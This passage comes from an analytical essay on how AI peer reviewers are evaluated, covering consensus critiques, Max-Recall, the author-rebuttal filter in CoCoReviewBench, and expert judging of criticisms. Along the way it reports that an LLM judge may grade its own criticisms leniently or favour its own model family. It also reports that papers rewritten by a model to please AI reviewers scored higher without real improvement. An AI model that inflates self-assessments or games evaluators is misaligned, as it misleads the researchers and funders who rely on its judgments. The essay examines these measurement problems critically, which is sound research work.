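Even the evidence about omissions is reliable only if the criticisms on the list are valid. When the list includes the four common misreadings, the perfect AI's coverage falls from 95% to 64%, and every point it "missed" is mistaken. Someone still has to check the missed criticisms against the paper, but there will usually be only a few, so this takes much less work than checking everything the AI wrote.

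High coverage may also overstate how many of a paper's flaws an AI has found, because some flaws are easier to notice than others. Suppose that 4 of the 20 flaws are obvious and 16 are subtle, and that each evaluator raises each obvious flaw with probability 0.9 and each subtle flaw with probability 0.15. Each evaluator still finds 6 flaws on average, but 90% of the flaws on the shared list are now obvious. An AI that found only the 4 obvious flaws would cover about 88% of the shared list, or 3.24 of 3.7 criticisms, while missing 80% of the paper's flaws.

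A defender of the rule could reply that obvious flaws are often the serious ones, and that a funder mainly wants to know whether an AI catches those. This is sometimes true. A missing control group, for example, is both obvious and fatal. But an error in a line of code can reverse a paper's conclusion without being visible in the text, so two evaluators are unlikely to both find it.

### The Unjournal's comparison of criticisms

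Klotzbücher and colleagues used the 14 lists in a small pilot. GPT-5.2 Pro rated each paper and returned a ranked list of its most important problems. The same model then acted as an LLM judge, comparing each human criticism with its own list, scoring any match from 0 to 100%, and explaining the choice.

The 30% threshold for a match is generous. The researchers told the judge to score related but distinct concerns at 40–60%, so two criticisms could count as a match even when the judge scored them as distinct. A second measure, weighted coverage, averages the match scores and gives unmatched criticisms a zero. It penalises weak matches, but it is only as accurate as the scores.

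Klotzbücher and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 Pro as an "independent judge", although it was deciding whether its own criticisms matched the humans'. A model could plausibly interpret its own vague sentence in the most favourable way. The researchers acknowledge that an LLM judge may give too much or too little credit and that people need to validate the scores. They also say that early manual checks are consistent with the automated results.

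The Unjournal's grant proposal describes four of the comparisons in more detail, and in at least two of them the automated scores look too high. The proposal names GPT-5 Pro as the judge, not GPT-5.2 Pro. It presents the results as very preliminary, and the four papers are illustrations, not an average for the whole pilot.

The best result was for a 2024 paper by Clancy on the benefits and risks of science. The judge reported that the AI had at least partly identified all three consensus critiques. Both the human evaluators and the AI questioned the paper's discount rate, which determines how much future benefits count, and its preference for the forecasts of superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) over those of experts in the field. Both also raised concerns about its treatment of AI risk, although The Unjournal notes that these concerns differed somewhat. With only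 three critiques in total, rejecting the match on AI risk would lower coverage from 100% to 67%.

The AI found seven of the eight consensus critiques (88%) of Dullaghan and Zhang's 2022 forecasting study, according to the judge. Several of the matches seem right. The human evaluators and the AI both criticized the study for drawing strong conclusions from a tiny sample of forecasters and questioned how it interpreted conditional forecasts. The AI missed the objection that forecasters could not discuss and update their predictions.

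One of the seven matches was the false one described earlier, which the judge had scored at 90%. Without it, coverage falls to 75%. Correcting the match would also lower the AI's precision if the AI's point matched nothing else. But that point was probably sound, since Dullaghan and Zhang had already acknowledged the problem it described.

Coverage was only 40% for a 2025 study by Peterman and colleagues, which combined earlier research on child development. The human evaluators concentrated on questions specific to the field, such as whether a common developmental questionnaire gives valid results in India and where to set clinical cutoffs. The AI paid more attention to the statistics of combining studies, including how much results varied between them. The Unjournal suggests that such differences would reflect taste and priorities. But if the questionnaire isn't valid in India, the AI missed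 a problem that could undermine the findings, and consensus critiques are good at revealing such omissions. The low coverage is not evidence against the AI's statistical points.

The 2024 paper on forest regeneration by Williams and colleagues is the most puzzling case. The judge again reported 88% coverage, yet the human evaluators placed the paper at the 50th percentile and GPT-5 Pro at the 87th. Chance in which evaluators The Unjournal recruited, together with the model's general leniency, might explain about 16 of the 37 points. If the evaluators and the model really noticed nearly the same problems, they would have had to weigh them very differently to produce the rest of the gap.

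The overlap may not have been real. The first criticism on the human list was that the statistical model had been trained on predictors from the same period as the outcome, which can make its predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. The judge rated this a 75% match with two AI criticisms, but The Unjournal thinks those were more about whether the results apply elsewhere. Other matches were more convincing. For example, the human and AI criticisms both included the difficulty of separating biological and socioeconomic conditions.

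If the AI did miss the first criticism, its high rating is easier to understand. Simple coverage counts every criticism equally, so an AI can miss the most damaging one and still get a high score. Weighted coverage has the same problem because it weights criticisms by how well they match, not by how important they are. An easy improvement would be to use the managers' severity labels to report coverage of "Necessary" criticisms separately.

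### Crediting a match with any reviewer

The opposite approach is to accept a criticism as sound if even one human reviewer raised it. *Beyond Rating*, published in April 2026, does this for conference papers. Its precision measure is the share of the AI's criticisms that match a point made by any of the paper's reviewers. For coverage, it uses a measure called Max-Recall. This compares the AI with each reviewer separately and keeps the highest result:

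Max-Recall = the largest value, over all reviewers k, of (criticisms by reviewer k that the AI also raised) / (all criticisms by reviewer k)

The reasoning is that experts focus on different things, so one review can't realistically contain everything that three to five people said. An AI that closely matches one expert can still be a good reviewer. Judging an AI against one expert is a sensible response to valid disagreement, and it avoids the main weakness of the consensus rule, which ignores most real flaws.

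In the invented example, the any-reviewer rule raises the perfect AI reviewer's precision from 9% to 51%, because the two evaluators together raised 10.2 of the 20 flaws. But a third human evaluator would have a precision of 41%, so the gap between the perfect reviewer and an ordinary one is still small. The rule also gives the AI credit for repeating unsound objections, which make up 28% of the combined list, compared with 5% of the shared list.

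Another problem with Max-Recall is that brief reviews can produce very high scores. If one reviewer listed two weaknesses and the AI raised both, its Max-Recall is 100%, even if it missed all ten weaknesses that another reviewer described. Scores also tend to rise with the number of reviewers, since each one adds another chance of a good match.

The researchers tested 15 AI systems on 1,000 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They used the model Qwen3-235B to split the reviews into separate points and decide which ones matched. The table shows their results for points about a paper's weaknesses.

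| AI reviewer | Max-Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 22% |

GPT-5.2 had lower precision than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond Rating* attributes the low precision of the leading closed models to their longer and more varied critiques, and considers it acceptable in exchange for a richer review. That explanation is plausible, but the extra points could also be wrong, and comparing them with the human reviews can't show whether they are. The results also lack a human baseline for these two measures. Scoring each human reviewer against the others would have shown whether 46% is good.

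The choice of papers makes the results harder to generalise. The researchers kept only reviews whose writers were confident, and excluded papers whose ratings had a variance above 1.5, which would rule out a paper rated 5, 6 and 8. So although the scoring rule allows reviewers to make different criticisms, the sample leaves out papers on which they reached clearly different verdicts, where a reference standard is most needed. About 70% of the remaining ratings were 5 or 6, on either side of the line between rejection and acceptance.

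The researchers also removed the appendix and related work section from each paper. If the AI reviewers received only this shortened version, some of their objections about missing details may have been false for the full paper, which would lower the reviewers' precision for a reason unrelated to their judgment.

Models with higher Max-Recall for weaknesses tended to make smaller errors in predicting human ratings (a correlation of −0.78). *Beyond Rating* concludes that an AI has to notice what human experts notice for its ratings to match theirs. This is useful for predicting reviews, but it doesn't show that the AI's criticisms are sound, because both measures use the same human reviewers as the standard.

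### Agreement among AI reviewers

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* gives reasons to be wary of having several AI systems review a paper and trusting the criticisms they share, even though additional AI reviews cost little. The researchers found that AI reviewers resemble one another much more than human reviewers do, which they call a hivemind effect.

The researchers had AI reviewers assess 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and compared the reviews using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meaning and wording have similar lists. Two identical reviews would have a similarity of 1. For reviews of the same paper, the average similarity was 0.88 among AI reviews and 0.81 among the actual ICLR reviews. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, and it grew when the researchers compared only weaknesses and questions.

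High similarity between reviews of the same paper isn't necessarily bad, since two perfect reviewers would both list every flaw. It is more worrying that AI reviews of different papers were also alike. GPT-5.1's had an average similarity of 0.65 and Claude's 0.55, compared with 0.47 for the ICLR reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. If two AI reviewers ask the same stock question about a paper, they haven't independently found a flaw in it.

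Embeddings also respond to style, so part of the effect may come from AI systems writing alike. Liang and colleagues' check against reviews of other papers suggests that GPT-4's points, at least, were mostly specific to the paper under review. It would be more informative to split the AI reviews into criticisms, count the shared ones, and have someone check how many of those are true.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only at 0.15 with human scores. If AI and human scores both reflected the same underlying opinion plus unrelated noise, the correlation between them would be the square root of the product of the AI–AI and human–human correlations. With a human–human correlation of about 0.3, that is √(0.49 × 0.3), or 0.38. The observed correlation is much lower, so AI reviewers apparently agree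 with one another largely for reasons that human reviewers don't share. The evidence isn't conclusive, because with 60 papers the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, which includes 0.38.

The researchers think the AI systems are more likely to share biases from similar training data than insight that human reviewers lack, though the latter is possible in principle. In a second experiment, which supports their view, they gave a language model the source text of each paper and an AI review of it, and told the model to rewrite the paper without any new experiments. They tried four sets of instructions and two rewriting models, and had three AI reviewers rate the results. The rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

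Most of the changes were to style, and many of the more substantive ones were interpretations that the papers' results didn't support. All three reviewers, which came from two different companies, still tended to give the changed papers higher scores, so their agreement was weak evidence that a paper had improved. This resembles the second case in the invented example, with writing style in place of the overlooked appendix.

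The researchers argue that human errors are less dangerous because they are spread over people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while errors from similar AI systems accumulate. This comparison is probably right, although human reviewers share some biases too.

AI-written text also weakens the consensus rule for reviews submitted by humans. If the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram Labs flagged were spread at random over papers with four reviews each, about 20% of papers would have at least two flagged reviews. A criticism that appeared in both would look like a consensus critique, even though the two reviewers might have asked the same chatbot. Researchers who compile lists of consensus critiques from recent conferences should at least remove the flagged reviews first. They would still miss cases in which reviewers took their main objections from a chatbot and wrote them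 in their own words.

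## The view that authors' replies and editors' decisions can separate sound criticisms from unsound ones

Counting only the criticisms that several evaluators share discards most of the sound ones. But at many conferences, the authors also answer the reviews in a written rebuttal, and the area chair weighs both sides in a meta-review. Authors know better than anyone what their paper contains, and chairs know the field and have less at stake. Conferences that publish their reviews usually publish the rebuttals and meta-reviews too, so researchers can use them as free expert opinions on the criticisms.

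In the tutoring example, the authors would reply that the appendix compares the children who left with those who stayed. If the chair agreed, a researcher could remove the evaluator's objection from the reference standard, and an AI reviewer would not be penalized for failing to raise it.

### From raw reviews to a filtered list

*CoCoReviewBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to 3,900 papers from ICLR (2017–2025) and NeurIPS (2021–2024). Each paper had at least three reviewers, and the authors had replied to at least three quarters of its reviews. The researchers took 300 papers from each conference year and balanced them across four bands of review scores. Language models did most of the work, for about $1,000 in total:

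1. A model splits each review into single points and pairs each point with the authors' reply to it. The points include praise and questions as well as criticisms.
2. A model sorts the points into 23 subcategories, such as experimental design or novelty of the method, under five headings: quality, clarity, significance, originality and policy.
3. Within each subcategory, a model groups points about the same subject, even if the reviewers took opposite sides.
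4. If reviewers in a group contradict one another, a model decides who was right, with the meta-review as a guide.
5. Other models look for replies in which the authors explicitly reject a reviewer's point, for instance by calling it a misunderstanding. A further model decides those disputes, again with the meta-review as a guide.
6. The researchers drop the losing points and keep the longest surviving point in each group.

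The researchers then compare an AI reviewer's comments with the surviving human ones, one subcategory at a time. If no human reviewer commented on a paper's statistics, the researchers ignore the AI's comments on statistics, so the AI isn't penalized for raising a subject the humans neglected.

### Subjects that reviewers don't mention

On average, one reviewer commented on 5.10 of the 23 subcategories, and all of a paper's reviewers together commented on 9.23. These counts make the reviews look somewhat less complete than they are, because the subcategories include plagiarism and breaches of anonymity, which a reviewer has no reason to mention if the paper has neither problem. More worryingly, only about 20% of papers received any comment on statistical rigour, and fewer than half of the reviews discussed significance.

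To see whether these gaps distort scores, the researchers split reviews written by four AI models into points on subjects that the human reviewers had covered and points on other subjects. They scored both sets against the same human comments. Points on other subjects scored 0.23 lower on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The differences were largest for correctness and thoroughness, the two ratings that depend most on the human comments. But clarity ratings were also 0.15 lower, and a comment's clarity shouldn't depend on whether a human raised the same subject. Some of the overall difference may therefore be because these points really were worse.

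Skipping subjects that no reviewer commented on also doesn't help much with the subjects reviewers discuss most. At least one reviewer commented on the experiments in 97% of papers, so the researchers almost never skip that subject. Suppose a reviewer complained that a dataset was too small, while the AI pointed out that the test data overlapped with the training data. Both points concern experimental design, so the AI could get a low score for a sound and more serious criticism.

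### How much the filter removes

Based on conflicts between reviewers, the researchers labeled at least one point as incorrect in 7.63% of reviews and 22.13% of papers. Based on conflicts with authors, they did so in 36.76% of reviews and 75.72% of papers. They examined 50 conflicts with authors and found that reviewers had misunderstood the paper's contribution, overlooked details in the paper, or relied on mistaken beliefs about earlier work. For example, one reviewer confidently wrote that a paper's theorems followed from standard techniques in particular earlier publications. The authors replied that those publications didn't contain the results, and the chair acknowledged that the method was new.

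The 36.76% figure is the share of reviews with at least one incorrect point. It does not mean that more than a third of reviewers' points were wrong, since the average review contained nine or ten. The reviews contained about 134,800 points in 115,900 groups, and the filter kept one point from each of 108,600 groups as a reference, so it removed only about 6% of the groups entirely. The share for criticisms alone must be higher, because authors have little reason to dispute praise. Even so, most of the filtered standard is the original reviews with the duplicates removed.

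### Rankings under word overlap and the filtered standard

The researchers compared 18 AI models using their own measure and two older ones based on shared words, BLEU and ROUGE-L. For their own measure, the LLM judge, GPT-5-Mini, rated from 1 to 5 how well each AI review agreed with the human comments. They repeated the comparison using only the points that the filter had labelled incorrect. The table shows results for four of the models and for human reviewers, whom the researchers scored against the other reviewers of the same paper. The last two columns exclude comments on the clarity of figures and tables, because the models received only text.

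| Reviewer | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Agreement with accepted points | Agreement with rejected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.73 | 17.54 | 3.55 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 12.48 | 3.89 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.78 | 16.42 | 3.70 | 3.22 |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 2.12 | 18.75 | 3.39 | 3.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.32 | 18.79 | 3.32 | 2.85 |

GPT-5.2 ranked last of the 18 models on both word-overlap measures but first on agreement with the accepted points. Llama 3.3 70B had the best word-overlap scores but agreed with the accepted points less than human reviewers did. The researchers conclude that the older word-overlap measures reward surface similarity. The ranking based on agreement with the accepted points is more plausible.

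However, the order probably changed mainly because an LLM judge replaced word counts, not because of the filter. Ranking the 18 models by their agreement with the *rejected* points gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, may also have favoured its own family, since the two highest-ranked models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-Mini.

*CoCoReviewBench* calls its main measure "Correctness", but the instructions to the judge call it "Alignment", which is more accurate. Human reviewers agreed much more with the accepted points than with the rejected ones, while GPT-5.2 agreed almost equally with both. The researchers see this as a sign that AI reviewers may reproduce human mistakes. GPT-5.2 may instead write about so many things that it partly matches almost any point. Or some of the rejected points may have been sound, in which case GPT-5.2 was right to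 raise them.

### Checking the labels by hand

The researchers hired doctoral students in machine learning to check the labels for 50 papers. The accuracy figures below give longer reviews more weight.

| Decision checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grouping points on the same subject | 93.41% |
| Sorting points into subcategories | 85.45% |
| Which reviewer was right | 81.40% |
| Whether the reviewer or the authors were right | 66.83% |
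| – accepted papers only | 79.76% |
| – rejected papers only | 50.03% |

On rejected papers, the filter settled about 50% of disputes correctly by the students' standard, which is no better than chance. Earlier mistakes in sorting the points explain little of this, since 31% of the decisions between reviewers and authors were wrong even where the sorting was right.

Before building the dataset, the researchers tested six models on each step and chose the one that agreed most with the others. They chose DeepSeek-R1 to settle disputes with authors, where it scored 89 out of 100 for agreement with the majority. Its decisions looked much worse when people checked them, which is another reason not to treat agreement among AI models as evidence of accuracy.

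The researchers defend their labels by arguing that negative meta-reviews biased the students who read them toward siding with the reviewer, even when the authors had refuted the criticism. In one of their two examples, both from rejected papers, a reviewer questioned a method's novelty, claiming that ordinary graph networks had the same mathematical property. The authors explained why those networks didn't have it. The chair rejected the paper mainly for unclear writing and didn't settle the dispute.

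In the other example, the authors had reused training settings from earlier papers, and a reviewer took this as evidence that their model was closely related to existing ones. The argument was weak, and the authors reasonably replied that the settings had nothing to do with what was new in the method. But the chair recommended rejection and wrote that the reviewers were still concerned that the work seemed incremental, which was this reviewer's underlying complaint. A student who sided with the reviewer could have been influenced by those remaining doubts about novelty, not just by the meta-review's negative tone.

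Two selected examples can't show how often the students were biased. If a negative meta-review pushed them to side with reviewers, a positive one probably pushed them to side with authors. The 79.76% for accepted papers would then be too high for the same reason that 50.03% would be too low.

### Why a rejection doesn't settle each point

The reviewers of a typical paper in this dataset made about 35 points between them, but the chair has to justify only one decision. A chair can reject a paper for one serious flaw without working out whether the other complaints were fair. Acceptance is no better evidence about individual points, because a chair can agree with a criticism but consider it too minor to matter.

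The researchers measured this problem by having GPT-5-Mini rate how well meta-reviews covered the disputed points, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.58 for papers with one to four incorrect points and 2.85 for papers with five or more. The researchers accept that a meta-review is only a coarse guide and can't serve as ground truth for every detail.

If the chair didn't address a dispute, the model has to decide it, and its instructions can conflict. It is supposed to rule against a reviewer whose claim is based on a factual error about the paper, but also to rule for the reviewer if the meta-review is neutral. The prompt contains the criticism, the reply and the meta-review but not the paper, so the model can't check what the appendix contains. The researchers designed the filter to avoid relying on a language model's opinion of who is right, because such models often lack expertise,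 but the filter still relies on that opinion for disputes the chair didn't address.

The NeurIPS experiments showed that decisions also vary between committees. Where two committees disagreed about a paper, the same criticism and reply could easily have led to opposite labels, depending on which chair wrote the meta-review.

### Reasons to defend and reasons to concede

Authors have a stake in the outcome when they answer reviews. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), replies can change a paper's outcome, especially for borderline submissions. An author therefore has a reason to dispute a damaging criticism even if it is right. Authors also have a reason to concede a harmless criticism that is wrong, because running a pointless extra experiment might take an afternoon, while arguing might annoy the reviewer who sets the score.

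Conceding seems to be far more common. In *GoodPoint*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to label authors' replies to reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers. They counted a criticism as valid if the authors agreed with it, and as successful if the authors also promised a revision or deferred the matter to future work. Two members of the team labelled 111 criticisms by hand and agreed on 87.4% of the validity labels, but Cohen's kappa was 0.000, which means their agreement was no better than chance.

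A result like this is possible when almost all the labels are the same. If one person had marked all 111 criticisms as valid and the other had marked 97, they would agree on 87.4% and kappa would be exactly zero. Mun and colleagues prefer a measure that corrects for lopsided labels and gives 0.748, but it is the raw agreement on a different scale. To filter out bad criticisms, people need to agree on which few the authors rejected, and this check provides no evidence that they can.

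Authors' replies become a weaker standard when authors politely concede unsound criticisms, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers make 100 criticisms, of which 80 are sound. If authors dispute 60% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones, 72 sound and 8 unsound criticisms go undisputed, so 90% of the undisputed criticisms are sound. Now suppose authors become more cautious and dispute only 25% of the unsound criticisms, but still 10% of the sound ones. Then 83% of the undisputed criticisms are sound, only slightly more than the original 80%. Of the 13 disputed criticisms, 8 are sound, so discarding every disputed criticism would remove more sound criticisms than unsound ones.

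*CoCoReviewBench* doesn't treat authors' replies as always correct, since the meta-review can count against them. But it relies only on explicit disagreement, and its researchers acknowledge that it misses reviewers' errors when authors reply too mildly or not at all. Mistaken criticisms that authors politely accept therefore stay in the reference standard.

In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use authors' replies to measure how actionable a criticism is. They matched 75,542 criticisms of ICLR 2024 papers with the replies. Criticisms that had already led to a revision rank highest, followed by those that drew a specific plan to revise, a vague promise, a defence without changes and, last, an evasive answer. This is a sensible method for their goal of training an AI to give practical advice. It would be a poor test of soundness, because a criticism about a mislabelled axis, which authors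 can fix in minutes, would tend to outrank one that calls for rerunning a two-year trial with a better control group. Wu and colleagues also leave out criticisms they couldn't match with a plausible reply, and authors may stay silent on the points they can't answer.

Other systems use replies without treating them as verdicts. In *ActReview* (2026), GPT-5.4 reads the authors' reply to a vague criticism and rewrites the criticism as a specific suggestion. People who checked 500 of the rewritten criticisms found 84.8% acceptable. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), a second AI plays the author and challenges each criticism for up to three rounds, using evidence from the full paper. Unlike a real author, this AI has no career at stake, but it also has no access to details of the research that the paper leaves out.

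Real replies may also be partly written by AI. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) lists several tools that help authors draft rebuttals. If authors use one, a fluent, confident reply is weaker evidence that they have a good case.

### What authors think when nothing is at stake

One way to avoid these incentives is to ask authors privately. Mun and colleagues had 13 authors, mostly doctoral students, judge AI criticisms of their own papers. They judged 72.3% of Gemini 3 Flash's criticisms valid, compared with 41.5% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These authors had nothing to gain by conceding a point, though some may still have been protective of their work.

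The same study found that Gemini 3 Flash's precision was 12.8% against a much stricter standard, which included only criticisms that several reviewers had raised and that the authors had accepted and acted on. The two figures come from different papers, so the gap is only a rough guide. But it is large enough to suggest that the papers' authors would have accepted many of the AI criticisms that didn't match the strict list.

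Authors can also be wrong when they are being honest. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021 and promised that reviewers, chairs and co-authors wouldn't see the answers. The median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, even though the question included the conference's recent acceptance rate of about 21%, and the conference went on to accept 25.8% of submissions. Predictions above 35% were unrelated to a paper's actual chances.

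Experience didn't improve authors' predictions much. Rastogi and colleagues scored the predictions by average squared error, where lower is better. Authors the conference had invited to serve as chairs scored 0.33, while giving every paper a 25% chance of acceptance would have scored about 0.19.

In the survey, authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the decision contradicted the author's ranking 34% of the time. But co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other almost as often (32%). Rastogi and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that papers have a single true quality, since authors should be the people most likely to know it. At the very least, an author's reply about a paper's importance is one person's opinion, and co-authors may disagree with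 it.

In more than 30% of responses about papers that the conference later rejected, authors said they had a higher opinion of their paper after reading the reviews. Only 12.3% of the possible responses came in at this stage, so the respondents may not be typical, and authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked.

Authors can still be reliable on questions of fact, such as whether the appendix contains a comparison of the children who left, because they can point to the page. Their overconfidence matters much more when the question is whether a result is new enough or a weakness is serious. A filter based on replies would probably work better if it dealt only with factual disputes and someone checked the page the authors pointed to.

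### Replies and revisions at The Unjournal

The Unjournal removes one of the main incentives because it doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors can't win acceptance by conceding a mistaken criticism. They may still want to defend themselves, since the evaluations are public, but they can also ignore the evaluations. Klotzbücher and colleagues report that only 16 of the 57 evaluations they tracked (28%) received a formal written response.

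When an author doesn't reply, it is hard to know why. The author might agree with every criticism, or might have a paper forthcoming in a journal and no time to argue. Authors who do reply are probably unusual, either because the evaluation annoyed them or because they found it useful.

Revisions are rarer but more convincing. Klotzbücher and colleagues found clear evidence that authors had substantially revised at least 5 of the papers in response to the feedback, and one revision added a net 3,000 lines or more. Another 7 authors said they intended to update their papers. Authors have little reason to rewrite part of a paper just to be polite when nobody is deciding whether to accept it, so they probably believed that at least some of the criticisms were right. To find out which ones, someone would have to compare the old and new versions point by point, or ask the authors.

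## The view that fresh experts should judge each criticism

Authors know their papers well, but they have reasons to defend them. A specialist who had no part in the paper or its reviews has no such reasons. Researchers can give this specialist the paper and a list of criticisms, some by people and some by an AI reviewer, and ask which are right. The AI's criticisms then no longer have to match anyone else's to count as correct. In the tutoring example, the specialist would find the comparison in the appendix and mark the human evaluator's objection as incorrect, and would do the same if the AI had raised it.

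### Mistakes in human reviews

Researchers first used this method to look for mistakes in conference reviews. In ReviewCritique (2024), Jiangshu Du and colleagues checked reviewers' descriptions of a paper's weaknesses one sentence at a time. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, object that single sentences don't capture the logic of a criticism. For example, "A third of the children left, so nobody should trust the result" starts with a true statement but also depends on the unstated premise that the children who left differed from those who stayed.

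Ryu and colleagues had a language model write out the stated and unstated premises of each argument in a review. Fifteen graduate students in AI, working in groups of three, rated the premises for accuracy. The students covered 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. A weakness counted as misinformed if it was incorrect or relied on an incorrect premise, and a question counted as misinformed if the paper already answered it. By this standard, 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions were misinformed.

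The figure for questions is harder to interpret, because a reviewer may ask about something the paper explains badly. The students also chose the papers and could read the authors' replies, so some verdicts may reflect the authors' side of the argument. Krippendorff's alpha had a median of 0.489 across the groups, even after the students rechecked the points they disagreed on. The 15.2% is therefore a rough estimate, but a great many verdicts would have to be wrong for the true figure to be close to zero.

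### 45 scientists and 82 papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) applies the method to human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists. Thirty were professors or research scientists, and the rest were postdoctoral researchers or doctoral students. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the reviews of each paper, and the version the reviewers saw was available as a preprint.

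Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same version. They also received any supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for sites likely to carry the published paper or its reviews. Kim and colleagues split the human reviews into individual criticisms by hand. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, about a third of which were written by AI. They spent about seven minutes on each verdict, counting two verdicts for criticisms that two scientists judged, which is not long for checking a complicated statistical objection.

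The scientists rated each criticism on three scales:

- Correctness: whether the main point is right and clearly stated. The instructions were to answer no in case of any slight doubt.
- Significance, for correct criticisms only: 2 for an insightful point that would improve the paper, 1 for a small point worth keeping, such as a typo, and 0 for one the reviewer should have left out.
- Evidence, for correct criticisms with a significance of at least 1: whether the quotations or reasoning are enough to support the point.

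The composite measure is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are correct, are rated 2 for significance and come with sufficient evidence. A correct complaint about a typo does not meet all three criteria, and neither does a serious objection without sufficient evidence.

The scientists could tell which criticisms came from an AI. Each AI criticism had a title, quotations and comments of several sentences, while each human criticism was a plain paragraph. The closing questions also used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1". Scientists who distrust AI could have rated its criticisms lower, and enthusiasts could have rated them higher.

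### GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer

After rating the criticisms of a paper, the scientist also named its best and worst human reviewers. The table gives averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
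| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more significant. On the composite score, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 20. The differences between the top-rated human and the other two models could be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

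GPT-5.2's lead is probably due in large part to the instructions. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms each and told them to leave out minor issues. The human reviewers had no such limit and averaged nearly nine points. A human who lists five serious flaws and five typos scores 50% on the composite, while an AI that lists only two serious flaws scores 100%. Because the composite is based on shares, the limit is more likely to be an advantage for the AI, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar.

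The order reverses if one counts criticisms instead. The number that the scientists approved on all three scales was 544 for top-rated humans, 259 for GPT-5.2 and 244 for lowest-rated humans, counting a criticism twice if two scientists approved it. A few very long reviews may explain some of the gap, since one human review contained 72 points. Still, top-rated human reviewers gave authors about twice as many useful criticisms as GPT-5.2 did, along with more that weren't worth reading.

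The scientists also compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%. Even with ties counted in the AI's favour, they rated the top human review above GPT-5.2's slightly more than half the time.

The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage in one respect, because the scientists chose the best human reviewer after rating everyone's criticisms, and so would tend to choose someone whose criticisms they had happened to like. The AI reviewers were not selected this way. On the other hand, the journals published some of these papers and reviews as early as 2020, so the models may have been trained on them. All the papers were good enough to be published eventually, so the results may not apply to weak submissions.

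### Criticisms that no human had raised

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%). The scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also raised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By these figures, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were new, although the new ones were less often highly significant.

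This is the best evidence so far against measuring the soundness of AI criticisms by whether they match human reviews. A researcher who used that measure on these papers would have mislabeled about 33 of every 100 AI criticisms. She would have counted about 21 correct ones as false alarms because no human had raised them, and about 12 incorrect ones as sound because a human had. If she had assumed that every AI criticism was correct, she would have mislabeled about 16.

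The true contrast between shared and new criticisms may be larger than measured. GPT-5.4 compared each AI criticism with more than 20 human ones, so even a low rate of false matches per pair adds up. A false match would put a new criticism in the shared group and make the two groups look more alike.

Judging criticisms one by one also can't reveal flaws that everybody missed. A specialist who reads ten criticisms can say how many are sound, which is what precision is supposed to measure, but would have to review the whole paper to say what is missing from the list. Kim and colleagues still use human reviews to measure coverage in PeerReview Bench, the automated test they built from the study. They count only human criticisms that passed on all three scales, which removes many mistakes but doesn't add flaws the reviewers overlooked.

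### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' comments into 16 kinds of weakness and 6 kinds of strength. The most common weakness, accounting for 54 of 260 comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, one criticism from GPT-5.2 was that a particle-physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it.

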